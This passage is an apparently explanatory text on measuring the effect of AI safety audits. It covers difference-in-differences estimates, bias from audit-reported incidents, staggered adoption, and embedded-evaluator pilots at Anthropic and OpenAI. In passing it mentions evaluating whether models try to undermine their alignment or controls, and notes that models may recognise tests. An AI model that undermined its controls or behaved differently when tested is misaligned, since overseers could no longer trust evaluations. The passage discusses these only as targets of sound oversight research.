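| Early group, reported incidents | 6 | 7.2 | +1.2 |
| Late group, reported incidents | 5 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

The early group's results alone suggest that audits prevented 3 incidents per million hours, but some of that group's decline might have happened without them. Comparing the two groups only in 2028 suggests that audits had no effect. A difference-in-differences analysis subtracts the late group's change from the early group's, −3 − (−1) = −2, and so estimates that audits prevented 2 incidents per million hours.

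Comparing the changes in audited and unaudited groups gives the correct effect of audits only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without them. This assumption is more plausible if the groups moved together in earlier years, which researchers can check. It often fails when organisations choose their own starting date. A developer that agrees to audits after an unusually bad year will probably have fewer incidents the next year whatever the auditors do.

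The same calculation on reported incidents gives 1.2 − (−0.5) = +1.7, so audits that prevented incidents appear to have caused them. This problem occurred in the Gujarat trial, where auditors under the reformed system reported pollution 0.10 standard deviations higher than auditors under the old one, although the reform reduced actual pollution. Anyone with only the audit reports would have concluded that the reform had failed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring outcomes independently of the audits, as the separate survey in Gujarat did.

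Staggered adoption, in which several groups start at different times, provides more comparisons, but comparing a new group with one that has already started can give a wrong estimate. Suppose the late group begins audits in 2029 and its actual incidents fall from 9 to 6, with 1 of the 3 due to the general trend and 2 to the audits. Over the same period, the early group's incidents also fall from 9 to 6, partly because its auditors have become more skilled. Subtracting one change from the other gives zero, although audits reduced incidents in both groups. Researchers should therefore compare each new group only with groups that have not started yet. A regulator with too few auditors to begin everywhere at once could also assign the starting dates at random, which would make the staggered start a randomised trial.

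### AI audit rules and embedded evaluators

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Comparing Illinois with other states would reveal little about the audits' effect, because a developer normally releases the same model in every state. If an audit leads it to fix the model, users in Texas benefit as much as users in Illinois. It would be better to compare developers that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't, provided that the second group isn't already being audited for other reasons.

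Voluntary audits have started sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The arrangements differ widely, and the table compares four of them.

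| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff; Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Six staff for four months |
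| OpenAI, Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |

The terms at Anthropic come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The terms at OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Critics doubt that OpenAI's programme meets the September pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. A study that grouped all these arrangements as one "embedded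 evaluators" regime would average over large differences in access.

The two companies would also make a poor natural experiment, because they began about a month apart, after a summer of serious incidents, and OpenAI was rebuilding its other safeguards in the same period. The small number of developers also limits the evidence. If two of six comparable developers adopt evaluators, there are 15 possible pairs of adopters. Even if the two adopters improve more than all the others, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 15, or about 7%, which is not significant at the usual 5% level.

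Comparisons within a developer could supply more cases. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, and a developer may make dozens of these. Two equally skilled teams could examine the same claims with the same budget, one with employee-like access and the other with only the final model and its documents. The teams would have to work separately until both had reported. If the first team found every problem that the second did, plus problems in a further 10% of the claims, about 80 claims would give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. This would test whether evaluators find more problems with wider access, but not whether finding them reduces harm.

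It would also test a theory of how embedded evaluation works. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of the final model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures and that models may recognise tests. If Apollo is right, the team with wider access should find problems mainly in training, internal use and company procedures. A rival theory is that evaluators help mostly because the developer's staff check their own work more carefully when outsiders may look at it. In that case, the staff should find more problems before the evaluators report any. A third theory is that hosting evaluators takes up the safety team's time and changes few decisions.

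### What to record before audits begin

Researchers can't reconstruct most of the necessary data later. They need incident counts from several years before the audits, defined the same way at every developer, including those that aren't audited. They also need a measure of danger that doesn't depend on how hard anyone looks for problems. For example, one outside team could apply a fixed procedure to a random sample of each developer's agent transcripts every three months, starting before the audits begin. The team should keep using the original procedure even after better ones appear, and report results from any new procedure separately.

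Developers should write down their safety claims, and how confident they are in each, before evaluators see them. Otherwise nobody can tell whether an evaluator corrected a claim or the developer had already changed its mind. For each audit, the record should include who chose and paid the evaluators, what they could see, how many hours they worked and what the developer redacted. For each problem, it should include who found it, at what stage of development, how serious it was and whether the developer changed anything as a result.

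The record should also include the hours that the developer's own staff spend helping the evaluators, and what those staff would otherwise have done. Six evaluators working for four months provide about two years of skilled labour. A developer could instead spend that money on its own safety team or on rewards for outsiders who report faults, so a fair comparison needs the number and severity of the problems that each option finds for the same amount.
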